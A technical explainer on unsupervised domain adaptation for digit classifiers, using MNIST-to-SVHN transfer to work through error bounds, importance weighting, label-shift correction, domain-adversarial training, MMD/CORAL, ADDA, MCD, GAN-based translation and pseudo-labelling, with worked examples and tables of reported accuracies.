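An MNIST network has a source error of about 1%. A domain classifier can separate padded MNIST images from house numbers almost perfectly by checking whether the margin is black. A class of large networks will therefore contain pairs that differ only when the margin is not black, such as one network that answers "1" to every image and another that answers "1" to images with a black margin and "7" to all others. These two agree on every MNIST image and disagree on nearly every house number, so the distance between the two distributions is close to 2. As Shu and colleagues note, the distance is always maximal for models of unlimited capacity when the supports do not overlap.

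Half the distance is then about 1, and the whole bound exceeds 100%. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound does not limit this network's error. It would have been as consistent with 90% accuracy on SVHN as with 25%.

The joint error λ can be small, so it is not what makes the bound useless. One network that Shu and colleagues adapted with unlabelled SVHN images classified 99.4% of MNIST and 73.3% of SVHN correctly, so for that kind of network λ is at most 0.6% + 26.7% = 27.3%. A larger network could first identify which collection an image comes from and then apply one of two networks that French and colleagues trained on labelled images, with 99.6% accuracy on MNIST and 95.7% on SVHN. If it always identified the collection correctly, its joint error would be 0.4% + 4.3% = 4.7%. A single classifier can therefore do well on both collections, but it is hard to find one using labels from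 MNIST alone.

Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds a further term to the bound:

4 √[ (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each collection and δ is the probability that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of images that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With 60,000 images from each collection and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.25 for V = 10 and 2.5 for V = 1,000. Modern networks have far more than a thousand adjustable weights and typically a very large VC dimension, so the bound would guarantee nothing about the error even for a much milder shift. Researchers mainly use it to decide which quantities a method should reduce.

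### Importance weighting

When the supports do overlap, a developer can correct for covariate shift directly. Shimodaira proposed importance weighting for this in 2000, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes it as the classical solution to domain adaptation. Each source image receives the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p and q are again the source and target distributions. An image that is seven times as common in the target as in the source counts seven times. Averaging the weighted loss over the source gives the target loss, because p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x). Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the more general weight q(x, y)/p(x, y). If the labelling rule is the same in both distributions it cancels from this ratio, and the weight depends only on the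 image.

Suppose a scanner starts to produce more faint strokes, and the developer has to choose between classifiers A and B. All figures except the weights are percentages:

| | Clear strokes | Faint strokes | All source images | All target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 90 | 10 | – | – |
| Share of the target | 30 | 70 | – | – |
| Weight | 0.33 | 7 | – | – |
| Error of A | 1 | 20 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
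| Error of B | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training selects A because A has the lower source error. In a sample of 1,000 source images, A misclassifies 9 clear and 20 faint ones. Weighted, these count as 9 × ⅓ + 20 × 7 = 143 errors, or 14.3%, which is A's true target error. The same calculation gives 7.9% for B, so weighted training selects B.

A domain classifier can supply the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of source and target images and outputs the probability c that an image comes from the target, the image's weight is c/(1 − c). In this example, 70 of every 80 faint images come from the target, so c is 0.875 and the weight is 7.

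Large weights make the estimate less precise, because the result then depends mostly on a few images. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the 1,000 images above it is 1,000²/5,000 = 200, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 200 images drawn from the target. Weighting also changes little if a flexible network already has almost no loss on any source image, since a weighted average of numbers near zero is still near zero.

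The method fails where the source has no support, because q(x)/p(x) then requires division by zero. Suppose half of the target images are ordinary light-on-black digits and the other half are negatives. Each ordinary digit has weight ½, and the source contains no negatives. If the brightness rule misclassifies all negatives and 1% of ordinary digits, its true target error is 50.5%, but the weighted source error, which silently omits the negatives, is 0.5%.

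With MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, this happens to almost all of SVHN. A domain classifier would give nearly all MNIST digits a weight close to zero, and larger weights only to the few that look most like house numbers.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the distribution of images within each class stays the same. A classifier therefore confuses the classes at the same rates as before, and a developer can use those rates to work out the new class frequencies.

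For example, a post office has a classifier that separates zeros from all other digits. Zeros make up 10% of the source. On held-out source images, the classifier answers "zero" for 90% of the zeros and for 5% of the other digits. These rates form its confusion matrix. On unlabelled forms from a new customer, it answers "zero" for 39% of the digits. If r is the true share of zeros on the forms, then

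0.90r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.39

which gives r = 0.4. Zeros should therefore have a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and other digits a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The developer can retrain with these weights or apply them to the existing classifier's output. If it gives a digit a 30% probability of being a zero, the weighted values are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47. Dividing by their sum raises the probability of a zero to 72%.

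With ten classes, the same reasoning gives ten linear equations, one for each predicted digit. They have a unique solution only if the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes well enough. A classifier that always predicts "1" would give no information about the class frequencies. The method also cannot handle a class that is missing from the source, because the classifier's response to it is unknown.

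The correction fails on SVHN because the images within each class differ as well as the class frequencies. The network is about 99% correct on MNIST, so the correction assumes that almost all of its answers on SVHN are right, but about three quarters of them are wrong. The estimated class frequencies would therefore mostly reflect the network's mistakes. Even the correct frequencies would not help much, because the change in class frequencies causes very little of the error.

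A developer may not be able to tell which correction applies. In the post office example, the classifier might answer "zero" for 39% of the digits because the new forms contain more zeros, or because their writers draw a rounder 6. Kumagai and colleagues point out that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Their own method doesn't require identifying the type, but it needs some information about the labels in the target. It uses two unlabelled sets with known, different shares of positive examples.

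### Why adaptation is impossible without assumptions

Zhao's monograph gives a short impossibility proof. Let A be a set of images that occur in the target but never in the source. Take two labelling rules that give opposite labels on A and agree everywhere else. The source data are identical under both rules, so a learner that sees only source data returns the same classifier for both. That classifier is wrong on every image in A under one of the two rules.

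With ten digits the result is worse. We can make ten possible labelling rules by keeping the labels outside A and adding a fixed number from 0 to 9 to every label inside A, starting again at 0 after 9. For any image in A, a classifier's answer is correct under exactly one of these rules, so its accuracy on A averages 10% over the ten. Under at least one rule it is 10% or less, which is no better than guessing. Unlabelled target images do not help, because they are the same under all ten rules.

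Nine of these rules are implausible for house numbers. Ben-David and colleagues themselves raise this objection to such constructions. They believe that in realistic problems with a rich enough class of classifiers, the labelling rule is "similarly simple" for the source and the target. This is reasonable for digits that people read easily in both collections, but it is an assumption and does not follow from the data.

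Covariate shift and a small joint error are still not enough. The two-pixel example has both, yet training can return the brightness rule.

### Matching the features can make things worse

Learning features whose distribution is the same for both collections can fail completely to solve the problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example on a number line. Source points lie evenly between −1 and 0 and have the label 1 if they are above −½. Target points lie evenly between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 if they are below 1½. A classifier that assigns the label 1 only between −½ and 1½ is right about every point, so the joint error is 0.

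Suppose a feature extractor adds 1 to each source point and subtracts 1 from each target point. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. Any classifier that uses these features and labels a given value correctly in one domain will label it incorrectly in the other. Its two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, so perfect accuracy on the source means 0% accuracy on the target. Matching the features has reduced the distance from its maximum to 0 but raised the joint error from 0 to 1.

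The same could happen with digits if a feature extractor placed house-number 7s where it places MNIST 1s. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces λ with the difference between the source and target labelling rules. Under covariate shift this difference is zero for the images, but it need not be zero for the features, because the extractor can give an MNIST 1 and a house-number 7 the same feature vector.

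Another problem is that the extractor might keep what separates 3s from 8s in handwriting but discard what separates them in photos of house numbers. The developer cannot detect this loss without target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* also argues that matching is too strict a requirement when the source and target partly overlap, and gives examples in which ordinary training on the source does better.

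### A lower bound from the class frequencies

If two collections have identical features, the network predicts each digit equally often in both. When the true frequencies differ, some of those predictions must be wrong. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)²

J_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class frequencies of the source and target, and J_Z is the same distance between their features. The bound applies if J_Y is at least as large as J_Z. To compute J_Y, let p and q be the two sets of class frequencies and m their average. Then

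J_Y² = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The proof in the paper is for two classes, but the bound also holds for ten because the squared distance between true and predicted class frequencies never exceeds the error rate. For the digit frequencies of the MNIST and SVHN test sets, J_Y² is about 0.02. If the feature distributions are identical, J_Z is 0, so the two error rates must add up to at least about 0.01 (one percentage point). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives the same lower bound for the target error alone when the source error is zero.

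Counting labels gives a stronger limit. The digits 1, 2 and 3 together make up about 32% of MNIST and 47% of SVHN. A network whose features have the same distribution on both datasets must predict these digits equally often on both. If it makes no errors on MNIST, it predicts them for about 32% of SVHN images, so it mislabels at least about 15% of SVHN images. More generally, its error rates on the two datasets must add up to at least about 15%.

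Neither limit explains the failure of the source-only model. The theorem does not apply to it because its features for MNIST and SVHN are far from identical, as Ganin and Lempitsky's maps showed. The limits concern networks adapted by matching features, such as Ganin and Lempitsky's domain-adversarial method, which has an error of about 64% on SVHN in the list by Saito and colleagues. Even if the features matched exactly, the class frequencies would force only about 15 of those 64 points.

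Zhao and colleagues also tested domain-adversarial training on MNIST, SVHN and USPS, with all images reduced to 16×16 greyscale. In four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. They attribute the decline to the different class frequencies in the datasets. This fits their theorem, but the experiment does not rule out that the decline came from features matching the wrong classes, as in the number-line example.

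### Assumptions that restore guarantees

Each remedy needs an assumption that excludes the labelling rules under which it would fail. The table lists the main assumptions and how well each one holds for the transfer from MNIST to SVHN.

| Assumption | Remedy that relies on it | MNIST to SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling rule is the same and the source covers the target images | Importance weighting | The labelling rule is nearly the same, but the source covers almost no target images |
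| Images within each class are the same | Label-shift correction | False |
| One classifier fits the matched features of both, and class frequencies are similar | Feature matching | Frequencies differ; the rest depends on the learned features |
| Images of a class form clusters with gaps between the classes | Training on the classifier's own predictions | Not guaranteed |
| Random changes keep the label and cover the new variation | Data augmentation | Partly true for brightness and contrast |
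| Some relation between image and label is stable across several sources | Domain generalisation from several sources | MNIST alone cannot show which relations are stable |
| Features learned elsewhere suit both source and target | Pretraining | Depends on the pretraining images |

Labelled target images reduce the need for any of these assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted sum of the two errors, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). If the distance is 2 and λ is 0.05, this bound is 0.53 for α = 0.5 and 0.11 for α = 0.9. However, a high α makes the result depend on a few labelled SVHN images, so the best α depends on how many are available and how far apart the two datasets are.

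Unlabelled images can also help check some assumptions before use. If a domain classifier separates the collections almost perfectly, that is a clear warning against importance weighting. Zhao describes a recent approach, testable learning with distribution shift, that makes such a check part of the guarantee. The learner receives labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and must either return a classifier with low target error or reject the target sample. For an MNIST network applied to house numbers, a sound test would have to reject the target sample unless the developer restricted the class of classifiers or the possible labelling rules much further.

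## Making source and target indistinguishable

One term of the error bound, the distance between source and target, shrinks if no domain classifier can distinguish source features from target features. Domain-adversarial training adjusts the feature extractor to make them indistinguishable. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in 2014, and later variants mostly keep this goal but compare the two sets of features in other ways. If MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers produce the same distribution of features, a label predictor that works on MNIST may also work on SVHN.

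### How domain-adversarial training works

Besides the feature extractor and the label predictor, the network has a domain classifier, which uses the same feature vector to compute the probability that an image comes from the target. Half of each training batch of 128 images comes from the labelled source and half from the unlabelled target. The label loss L_y uses only the source images. The domain loss L_d uses all of them, because the developer knows which dataset each image comes from.

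Training looks for a balance point of

E = L_y − λ L_d

The extractor and the label predictor change so as to lower E. The domain classifier changes so as to raise E, which means lowering its own loss. The number λ (unrelated to the joint error) sets how much matching the collections counts compared with accuracy on the source. If θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the weights of the extractor, label predictor and domain classifier, and μ is the learning rate, each step makes three updates:

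θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The method differs from ordinary training only in the minus sign before λ. With a plus sign, the extractor would learn to make the collections easier to tell apart. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier produces the minus sign. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, so standard training software can run the method. After training, the developer no longer needs the domain classifier.

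This example works through one update of a tiny network. Suppose each image is a single number x and the extractor has one weight w, so the feature is f = wx. The label predictor assigns probability S(vf) to class 1, and the domain classifier assigns probability S(uf − 2) to the target domain, where S(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights w, v and u all start at 1. The batch contains one source image with label 1 and one target image.

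| | Source image | Target image |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 3 |
| Feature f | 1 | 3 |
| Computed probability of "target" | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| ∂L_y/∂w | −0.27 | – |
| ∂L_d/∂w | 0.27 | −0.81 |

The domain gradients add up to −0.54. With λ = 1, the full gradient for w is −0.27 + 0.54 = 0.27, so a step with learning rate 0.1 lowers w from 1 to 0.973 and shrinks the gap between the two features from 2 to 1.95. In the same step, v rises to 1.027 and u rises to 1.054, which makes the domain classifier slightly better at separating the original features. Without the reversal, w would have risen to 1.081 and the gap would have grown to 2.16.

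The label loss pulls w up and the reversed domain loss pulls it down, and the two cancel exactly at λ = 0.5. This extractor's features match completely across the two collections only when w is 0, but then they carry no information about the label. A real extractor has many weights, so it may be able to remove the differences between the collections while keeping the differences between the digits.

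Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ during training because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first. If p is the completed share of the training, then

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

Gradient reversal has a weakness when the collections are very different, because once the domain classifier is confident and correct, its loss gives the extractor little gradient. Shu and colleagues instead swap the domain labels when they update the extractor, which gives a large gradient in that case. They found training more stable in some early experiments, although Ganin and Lempitsky had tried swapped labels and seen no significant improvement.

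### Results on digits and traffic signs

The table shows target accuracy in per cent for the original experiments and for those Shu and colleagues ran with their own implementation and instance-normalised input.

| Transfer | Original, source-only | Original, adapted | Shu and colleagues, source-only | Shu and colleagues, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.5 | 81.5 | 59.9 | 94.6 |
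| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.7 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| Synthetic traffic signs to photographs | 74.0 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 97.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2 | 71.1 | 82.4 | 68.3 |
| MNIST to SVHN | – | failed | 40.9 | 60.6 |

In the original experiments, adaptation closed 58% of the accuracy gap between the source-only model and a network trained on labelled target images for MNIST to MNIST-M, and 29% for SVHN to MNIST. Subspace alignment, an older method that maps the main directions of variation in the source features onto those of the target, closed only 8% and 6%, respectively.

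Ganin and Lempitsky call the transfer from MNIST to SVHN a failure of their method and give no accuracy for it. They think the method probably fails because a network trained on MNIST separates the two datasets so strongly. At the time, they knew of no other unsupervised method that could make this transfer.

Shu and colleagues showed that the failure is not inevitable. In their experiments, domain-adversarial training raised accuracy on SVHN by almost 20 points, but lowered it by 14 points from SVHN to MNIST, which is supposed to be the easier direction. The two groups used different networks, input processing and updates for the extractor, and Shu and colleagues chose their settings with 1,000 labelled target images. Any of these could explain why the method worked in opposite directions for the two groups.

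### Matching the wrong classes

Matching the features can pair the wrong classes, as in the number-line example. The extractor could place house-number 3s in the cluster of MNIST 8s, and house-number 8s with the MNIST 3s. If both digits are equally common, the domain classifier can't detect the swap because it never receives digit labels, and the swap doesn't raise the label loss because that loss uses only MNIST labels.

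With ten equally common digits, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair the target digits with the source clusters, and only one is entirely right. The average accuracy on the target over all these pairings is 10%, the same as guessing.

Shu and colleagues prove for two classes that the training goal permits such a result when the source and target supports do not overlap and the extractor can compute any function. The extractor can then map any set of target images to the features of class 1, as long as that set makes up the same share of the target as class 1 does of the source. If each class makes up half of each collection, the set can consist of all the target images of the other class.

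Real extractors cannot compute every function. A convolutional network applies the same filters to both datasets, so the features of a house-number 3 probably start out closer to those of an MNIST 3 than to those of a random MNIST digit. Shu and colleagues attribute the method's practical successes to such limits of convolutional networks and gradient training, and say that a theory of this effect is still an open problem.

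They also tested whether matching becomes less useful when the network is more flexible. In the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, they attached the domain classifier to different layers of the network. Attaching it to a later layer means that more layers can transform the features before the comparison. They then trained a linear classifier to estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target features. With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for fully separate ones. The estimates are lower bounds because the linear classifier may miss differences. L is the network's last layer, and L-7 is seven layers before it.

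| Layer | Divergence, at least | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-7 | 0.644 | 99.0 | 52.5 |
| L-6 | 0.486 | 99.2 | 60.3 |
| L-5 | 0.235 | 99.3 | 57.9 |
| L-4 | 0.012 | 97.0 | 40.0 |
| L-3 | 0.036 | 94.8 | 33.8 |
| L-1 | 0.002 | 98.6 | 35.0 |

Moving the domain classifier from L-5 to L-4, which adds one convolutional layer to the extractor, reduced the measured divergence almost to zero but also lowered target accuracy from 57.9% to 40.0%. With the classifier at L-6, MNIST and SVHN remained easy to tell apart, yet target accuracy was 60.3%. Placing it at L-2 or L-0 made training unstable and lowered accuracy even on MNIST.

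The accuracies in the table are too imprecise to show which layer is best. L-7, L-6 and L-5 are separated only by pooling, dropout and added noise, with no trainable filters, yet their scores vary by eight points. The drop at L-4 is larger than that. If Shu and colleagues normalised the images here, as their other scores suggest, the source-only model reaches 40.9%, so nearly perfect matching at L-4 brought no gain.

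The test also weakens a suggestion by Ganin and Lempitsky, who found that adaptation worked better when the source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high. They proposed monitoring these two errors in place of target labels. By that rule, L-1 would look much better than L-6.

### Matching means and covariances

A developer can also compare the source and target features without a domain classifier. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) divides such methods into three groups: those based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), those based on correlation alignment (CORAL), and others.

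Suppose the source features are −1 and 1 and the target features are −3 and 3. Both have a mean of 0, so matching the means alone would change nothing. MMD first turns each feature into a longer list φ(f) and then compares the means of these lists:

MMD² = ‖ mean of φ(f) over the source − mean of φ(f) over the target ‖²

With φ(f) = (f, f²), the two means are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so MMD² is 64. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors. It lets a program calculate MMD without writing out the lists that φ produces. With some common kernels, these lists are infinitely long, and MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

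CORAL compares the source and target covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its loss is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the example the variances are 1 and 9, so the squared difference is again 64. Training adds either loss to the label loss and adjusts the extractor to lower the total.

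Neither MMD nor CORAL prevents a class mismatch. For example, the source may have its 1s at −1 and its 7s at 1, while the target has them the other way round. If the two digits are equally common in both domains, both losses are zero, but a classifier that separates the source digits correctly will mislabel every target digit.

Ganin and Lempitsky compared a domain classifier with simple matching of means on Office, a dataset of photographs of 31 kinds of office object. They used the network of an earlier mean-matching method and replaced only its matching term with a domain classifier. With Amazon product pictures as the source, accuracy on webcam photographs rose from 59.4% to 67.3%. However, they also trained on all the unlabelled webcam photographs, unlike the earlier work, so the domain classifier may not account for the whole gain.

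### A separate extractor for the target

Adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA) trains separate feature extractors for source and target images. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (Choi, Rodriguez and Young, 2024) describes three steps. The developer first trains an extractor and a label predictor on labelled source images and freezes both. Next, the developer alternates between training a domain classifier and training a second extractor on target images, until the second extractor's features resemble those of the first. For testing, target images pass through the second extractor and then the original label predictor.

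The second step uses no labels, so the label loss can no longer counteract the effect of the domain classifier. Choi and colleagues repeated the method on all six transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Transfer | Target, source-only | Target, ADDA | Source, before | Source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 43.1 | 68.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| USPS to MNIST | 57.3 | 76.6 | 95.2 | 94.3 |
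| SVHN to MNIST | 57.1 | 69.1 | 86.9 | 36.6 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 23.7 | 32.9 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| SVHN to USPS | 59.7 | 60.6 | 86.9 | 77.8 |
| USPS to SVHN | 25.7 | 25.4 | 95.2 | 94.1 |

ADDA helped on five of the six transfers, but the networks adapted from MNIST to SVHN still misclassified two thirds of the house-number images. They predicted 1 more than any other digit, often mistaking 7s, 0s and 4s for 1s. Maps of the adapted SVHN features showed no distinguishable clusters for the digits.

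The results in the last column come from passing source images through the extractor meant for the target, which is why accuracy on SVHN could fall to 36.6%. A developer who knows where each image comes from can keep using the original extractor for source images without losing accuracy on them.

Choi and colleagues adapted every network for only 150 passes through the data because their computing time was limited, and they think the transfers with SVHN probably needed longer. Their source-only score from MNIST to USPS was also 43.1%, far below the 82.0% that French and colleagues reported. The replication is therefore better evidence of which transfers are hard than of how accurate ADDA can be.

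### Disagreement between two classifiers

The two-pixel example contained two rules that agreed on every training image and disagreed on every negative. Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD) uses this kind of disagreement to find target images whose labels the source does not settle. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, attach two label predictors with different random starting weights to one extractor. For a target image, they measure the discrepancy

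d = (1/K) Σ |p₁(k) − p₂(k)|

where K is the number of classes and p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the two predicted probabilities of class k. If one predictor gives a house number a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8, then d = (0.7 + 0.7)/10 = 0.14.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the extractor and both predictors to classify source images correctly.
2. Keep the extractor fixed and change the predictors so that they disagree as much as possible on target images while remaining accurate on the source.
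3. Keep the predictors fixed and change the extractor so that they disagree as little as possible on target images. Repeat this step two to four times for each batch.

Without the second step, the two predictors could become nearly identical, and comparing them would give no information. The third step moves target features away from class boundaries, towards regions where all predictors that fit the source data agree.

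From SVHN to MNIST, MCD raised accuracy from 67.1% to 96.2% with four repetitions of its third step. In the same comparison, MMD and domain-adversarial training both reached 71.1% and the original version of ADDA reached 76.0%, though these scores come from other papers. With MCD, the features of the target digits formed clear groups near those of the matching source digits, although the two sets did not fully coincide. The MCD digit experiments do not include the transfer from MNIST to SVHN.

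A larger test used VisDA, with computer-drawn objects as the source and photographs in 12 classes as the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Average over classes | Cars | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 52.4 | 59.1 | 81.0 |
| MMD | 61.1 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| Domain-adversarial | 57.4 | 44.3 | 51.9 |
| MCD | 71.9 | 64.0 | 88.6 |

MMD and domain-adversarial training improved average accuracy but made the network much worse at recognising cars and plants, as one would expect if matching moved some classes to the wrong place. MCD, with four repetitions, improved on the source-only model in all 12 classes.

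The two predictors can still agree on a wrong label. If the extractor has placed all house-number 3s among the MNIST 8s, both predictors will confidently output "8" and the discrepancy will be close to zero, which leaves MCD almost no training signal to move them.

### Translating the images

Another approach matches the images themselves. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. For domain adaptation, the generator redraws an MNIST digit in the style of a house number. The redrawn image keeps the label of the original, so a classifier can train on it.

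*From source to target and back* (Russo, Carlucci and colleagues, 2017) introduces SBADA-GAN, which translates images in both directions. One classifier trains on MNIST digits redrawn as house numbers. Another trains on real MNIST digits and classifies house numbers redrawn as MNIST digits. A class consistency loss trains the system to keep an MNIST 3 recognisable as a 3 after redrawing it as a house number and back again. Once training has settled, SBADA-GAN also trains on the redrawn house numbers, using its own predictions as labels, so it does not rely only on matching the two domains.

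*Learning to see across Domains and Modalities* (2019) reports separate scores for two classifiers and their weighted combination on the transfer from MNIST to SVHN. The classifier trained on redrawn MNIST digits reached 59.2%, the one applied to redrawn house numbers reached 50.9%, and the combination reached 61.1%. Russo and colleagues chose the weights using 1,000 target images. From SVHN to MNIST, the combination scored 76.1%, well below MCD.

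Translation lets a person see class mismatches by looking at the redrawn digits. Russo and colleagues gave the classification losses ten times the weight of the discriminator losses to stop the generator from switching labels, such as by turning 7s into 1s. Even so, *Class Distribution Alignment for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that SBADA-GAN often turned house-number 4s into 6s and 1s into 9s. The class consistency loss can't rule out such errors, because if one generator turns 3s into 8s and the other turns 8s into 3s, every digit returns to its own class.

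*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) shows the problem on a much simpler task, in which the target contains MNIST digits rotated by 90 degrees. Methods that matched only the distributions mixed up the digits here too. The paper's method corrected this with one randomly chosen pair, a digit and its rotated copy, and an extra penalty in the loss. However, a developer with unlabelled house numbers would have to identify at least one of them by hand to provide such a pair.

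### Comparisons from 2026

The experiments above mostly use thousands of unlabelled target images. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* tests the older methods with only 100 or 10 per class, and also tests them on datasets with spurious features. It chooses the settings for every method using ten labelled target images per class. Accuracies are in per cent.

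| Method | SVHN to MNIST, 100 per class | SVHN to MNIST, 10 per class | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.6 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 35.5 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.0 | 61.2 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| MMD, several kernels | 50.0 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 27.7 |
| CORAL | 75.4 | 63.6 | 50.9 | 31.7 |
| MCD | 79.1 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 30.7 |

With ten images per class, none of the four methods gained more than four points on the transfer from SVHN to MNIST, and MMD lost eleven. The paper's own method reached up to 91.3% in this setting. Its developers also ran the competing methods and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully, but the older methods' lower gains with fewer images are plausible because a distribution is hard to estimate from so few examples.

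On CelebA, all four methods did worse than the source-only model. The paper attributes this to the methods aligning spurious features, such as the background or a person's gender. The target in this test is also a single minority group, such as blond men, so it contains only one class. The difference in class frequencies between source and target would force errors even if the features matched perfectly.

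Another problem is deciding which adapted network to use. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) applied ten adaptation methods, including MMD, domain-adversarial training and MCD, to eleven transfers between collections of brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. They saved each network at many points during training and evaluated more than 80,000 saved models.

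When the researchers used target labels to pick the best saved model for each transfer, accuracy averaged 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on labelled target images. The 84.5% is somewhat inflated because they chose and scored the models on the same target images. They also tried 13 ways to choose a model without target labels. Even the best of these fell short by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6 points, and none was reliable across all transfers.

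The choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. For one transfer between two phases of the same Alzheimer's study, Xiong and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Chosen with target labels | Chosen without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 88.2 | 80.9 |
| MMD | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Domain-adversarial | 90.0 | 84.8 |
| MCD | 87.4 | 81.0 |

Each method scored five to eight points lower without the target labels, while the methods differed from one another by less than four points in either column. Combining the predictions of several selected models and labelling a small number of target images each narrowed the gap across the eleven transfers, but neither closed it.

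## Training on the classifier's own predictions for target images

Feature matching can pair the wrong classes because it compares the two collections as wholes. Other methods use the way the target images cluster. The classifier predicts labels for unlabelled target images, and training then treats some of these predictions as correct. On the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, two such methods reached 95% and 97% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on labelled house numbers. Both scores depend on choices the researchers made with knowledge of SVHN.

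### Clusters, pseudo-labels and entropy

According to the cluster assumption, images form groups, and images in the same group have the same class. A good boundary between two classes then runs through the sparse space between groups. Unlabelled images can help to place the boundary because they show where the groups are.

The simplest way to use them is to train on pseudo-labels. The developer trains a network on the source, lets it classify the target images, keeps the confident predictions and continues training as if these were true labels. Entropy minimisation has a similar effect but does not commit to a single label. The entropy of a prediction is

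H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

where p(k) is the predicted probability of class k. If a network gives a house number a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, the entropy is 0.33. At 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.67, and if all ten digits are equally likely it is 2.30. Adding the average entropy of the target predictions to the loss makes the network more confident on target images, which pushes the boundaries out of the dense regions.

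Neither technique checks whether a prediction is right. Let p be the probability of a 3, with an 8 as the only alternative, and let s be the score for 3 minus the score for 8. Then

dH/ds = −s p(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, s is positive, so a step that lowers the entropy raises s further. This happens whether the image shows a 3 or an 8. If it shows an 8, the network becomes more confident in its mistake and more likely to mislabel similar 8s as 3s in the next round.

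When a network starts with poor accuracy, training on its own predictions can reinforce its errors. Suppose ten similar images of house numbers all show an 8. If the network labels seven of them correctly, training tends to correct the other three. If it labels seven as 3s, training tends to change the three correct labels to 3 as well. A network trained only on MNIST, with 25% accuracy on SVHN, will start with the wrong majority label in many such groups.

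Training on pseudo-labels does not help when the classifier gives each cluster the wrong label, even if the clusters are perfect. In the two-pixel example, the negatives form two tight groups, one for each digit. The brightness rule gives every image in a group the same label, and a network that follows this rule confidently makes predictions with entropy near zero. Training it on those predictions would change nothing, so its accuracy would stay at 0%. The unlabelled images show which images belong together, but the digit labels still have to come from the source data.

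In *Domain Confusion with Self Ensembling for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2018) trained the same adversarially matched network twice with identical settings. It made most of its mistakes on 7s and 8s in one run, and on 3s and 7s in the other. Pseudo-labels from these two networks would therefore reinforce different errors.

### Asymmetric tri-training

One way to get cleaner pseudo-labels is to require two classifiers to agree. Saito and colleagues attach three classifiers to one feature extractor. Two of them label the target images, and the third learns only from those pseudo-labels and makes the final predictions.

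All three classifiers first train on MNIST. A house number then receives a pseudo-label if the two labelling classifiers predict the same digit and at least one of them gives it a probability above 0.95. The labelling classifiers continue training on MNIST and the pseudo-labelled house numbers. After each round, the program discards all pseudo-labels and assigns new ones. It considers 5,000 house numbers in the first round and more in later rounds, up to 40,000.

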